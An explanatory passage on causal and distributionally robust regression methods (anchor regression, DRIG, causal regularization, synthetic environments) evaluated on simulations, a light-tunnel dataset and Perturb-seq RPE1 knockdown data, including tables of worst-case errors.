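The method can work well even with weak environments when its assumptions hold. In one simulation, an anchor slightly shifted an input that was an effect of the outcome. Across three stronger changes to that input, the worst-case error averaged 13.85 for least squares, 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.22 for the synthetic environments, compared with about 4.01 for the causal function. The simulation's weak anchor and unusual noise favoured the new method, and each method used the setting that did best on the test data.

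Results were less clear with a neural network and a nonlinear causal function. Least squares had an error of 0.50 under the training conditions and 5.01 under the worst of three shifts. With λ = 5,000, the errors were 1.46 and 2.30, while the causal function's error was about 1 throughout. The network came closest to the causal function at λ = 100 or 500, so the λ that was best for learning the function was not the best for these shifts. Yang and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

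### Typical and worst environments on RPE1 knockdowns

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each additional knockdown environment helps. They trained linear models on about 5,000 RPE1 cells, drawn from the controls and up to ten knockdown environments, and tested them on the 50 knockdowns that were hardest for least squares. The table gives the worst-environment error, averaged over 20 draws of the training data.

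| Knockdown environments in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG and synthetic combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

With several real environments, the synthetic method applies its check within each one. It does best relative to DRIG when there are few knockdowns. Extra environments hardly improve it, while DRIG depends on them and performs better by the time there are ten. Adding data from the ten environments to the training set for ordinary least squares lowers its error from 1.113 to 0.821, more than two thirds of the way to DRIG's 0.688. Much of the benefit therefore comes from just including knockdown cells in the training data.

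Except for least squares, each entry is the method's lowest test error across its settings. With control cells alone, the best λ was always the largest that Yang and colleagues tried.

Berarducci and colleagues instead tested on all 417 unseen knockdowns. They trained on two environments, one with all the control cells and the other with 1,120 cells in which one of four input genes was knocked down, and chose γ by cross-validation on these cells. Least squares had a lower error than causal regularization in 75.3 percent of the unseen knockdowns. The differences were mostly small, but causal regularization made larger improvements in a minority of environments. Robust methods usually predict slightly worse in most environments and better in a few.

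The method's guarantee for the chosen γ covered only 198 of the 417 test environments, according to the researchers' approximate classification.

With 100 cells from each training environment, the result reversed, and least squares did better in only 22.8 percent of test environments. Cross-validation had selected a weaker penalty, 0.28 instead of 1.93, so the improvement did not come from enforcing invariance more strongly. Least-squares slopes are imprecise in small samples, and the penalty may have helped mainly by reducing their variance. A comparison with ridge regression on the same 200 cells would show how much of the improvement came from using separate environments.

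### Finding causes in the light tunnel

Berarducci and colleagues also used the light tunnel, but their task was to recover the causes of an infrared reading rather than to predict it. Five of the 17 inputs directly affect the second sensor's reading: the three lamp colours and two nearby LEDs. They fitted curved functions to each of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 environments and tested which inputs had a clear effect in each fit.

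In the 857 pairs where cross-validation chose some regularization, least squares found an average of 3.23 of the five causes and causal regularization found 3.19. Causal regularization correctly left out 68.1 percent of the 12 non-causes, compared with 64.1 percent for least squares. The reported p-value for this improvement is tiny, but the same 53 environments appear in many pairs, so the test overstates the evidence. The setting also favored least squares, because none of the inputs was an effect of the infrared reading, and such inputs could have misled least squares.

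### Shifts in directions never seen in training

Anchor regression and DRIG protect against stronger versions of the shifts in the training data. A knockdown of a different gene may shift the inputs in a new direction, and the training data may then be compatible with several values of the worst-case risk. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) look for the predictor with the lowest risk in the worst case over both the possible shifts and all linear causal models that fit the training data.

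Suppose there are two input genes with hidden confounding, and the training environments shift only gene 1. This determines gene 1's causal slope, say 1, but leaves gene 2's open. The analyst must therefore limit how large the causal slopes can be. If their squares add up to at most 4, gene 2's slope lies between −1.73 and 1.73. For a model with slopes b₁ and b₂, the worst-case risk is

R₀ + γ(b₁ − 1)² + γ′(1.73 + |b₂|)²,

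where R₀ is its risk on control cells, and γ and γ′ limit the mean squares of the shifts in gene 1 and gene 2. The last term reflects the possibility that the true slope is as large as allowed and has the opposite sign to b₂.

If γ′ is 4, using a slope of 1 for gene 2 adds 29.9 to the worst-case risk, while leaving gene 2 out adds 12, which no model can avoid. The best model ignores the inputs along new directions when shifts in those directions are large, but keeps part of their predictive value when the shifts are small. Anchor regression leaves out the last term, so it gives gene 2 whatever slope helps prediction in the training environments.

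Kostin and colleagues tested this on Perturb-seq data with 28 outcome genes, using the three genes most strongly correlated with each outcome as inputs. They trained the models on control cells and cells with one input gene knocked down, then tested them on mixtures of that knockdown and knockdowns of the other two inputs. When the test data contained only the knockdown seen in training, anchor regression and DRIG did best. When a third of the test cells came from an unseen knockdown, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the new predictor did better than all three. Its lead grew as the share of cells from unseen knockdowns increased.

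Robust methods such as anchor regression and DRIG are not always a safe default. Least squares may work better for an analyst who trains on a few knockdowns and expects different ones.

### Using a few cells from the new environment

A few measured outcomes from the new environment can help an analyst choose between causal and ordinary predictors. Kostin and colleagues (2026) analyse this with an example in which X₁ and X₂ cause the outcome, and the outcome affects X₃ and X₄. All noise terms have variance 1. The new environment shifts X₁, X₂ and X₃ by t and leaves the mechanism of X₄ unchanged. The table shows the risk of models trained only on the old data.

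| Inputs in the model | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 2 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| X₁, X₂ (the causes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂, X₄ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 2.11 |

The model with X₄ is always better than the purely causal one, because an effect of the outcome is a useful predictor as long as its mechanism stays the same. If the training environments differ only in X₁, invariant causal prediction returns only X₁. X₁ is a cause, but the resulting model does worst at every shift in the table because it omits the other cause.

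Kostin and colleagues propose training one model on the old data for each candidate set of inputs. They then fit a regression to the new cells alone and discard any candidate that differs too much from it. They combine the remaining models, drop any that lie too far from the combination, and repeat. If they discard every candidate, they use the regression fitted to the new cells.

The number of new cells needed to choose between two models is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in their risks. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. In the example, the risks of the model with all four inputs and the model without X₃ differ by 1.61 at t = 4 but by only 0.007 at t = 1.2. A few cells are therefore enough to recognise a large shift, and choosing the wrong model after a small shift increases the risk only slightly.

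Medium-sized shifts cause the most trouble. In simulations with four new cells, the procedure did worse under these shifts than the best invariant model, especially when it started with many candidates. With eight cells, the problem was much smaller. The theory requires a minimum number of new cells that grows with the number of inputs, so these numbers don't carry over directly to a model with hundreds of genes.

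On the RPE1 data, where no subset had passed the invariance test, Kostin and colleagues started from all 512 subsets of the nine inputs. Including every subset uses no causal knowledge, so any improvement the procedure gives on these data comes from the cells measured in the new environment, not from invariance.
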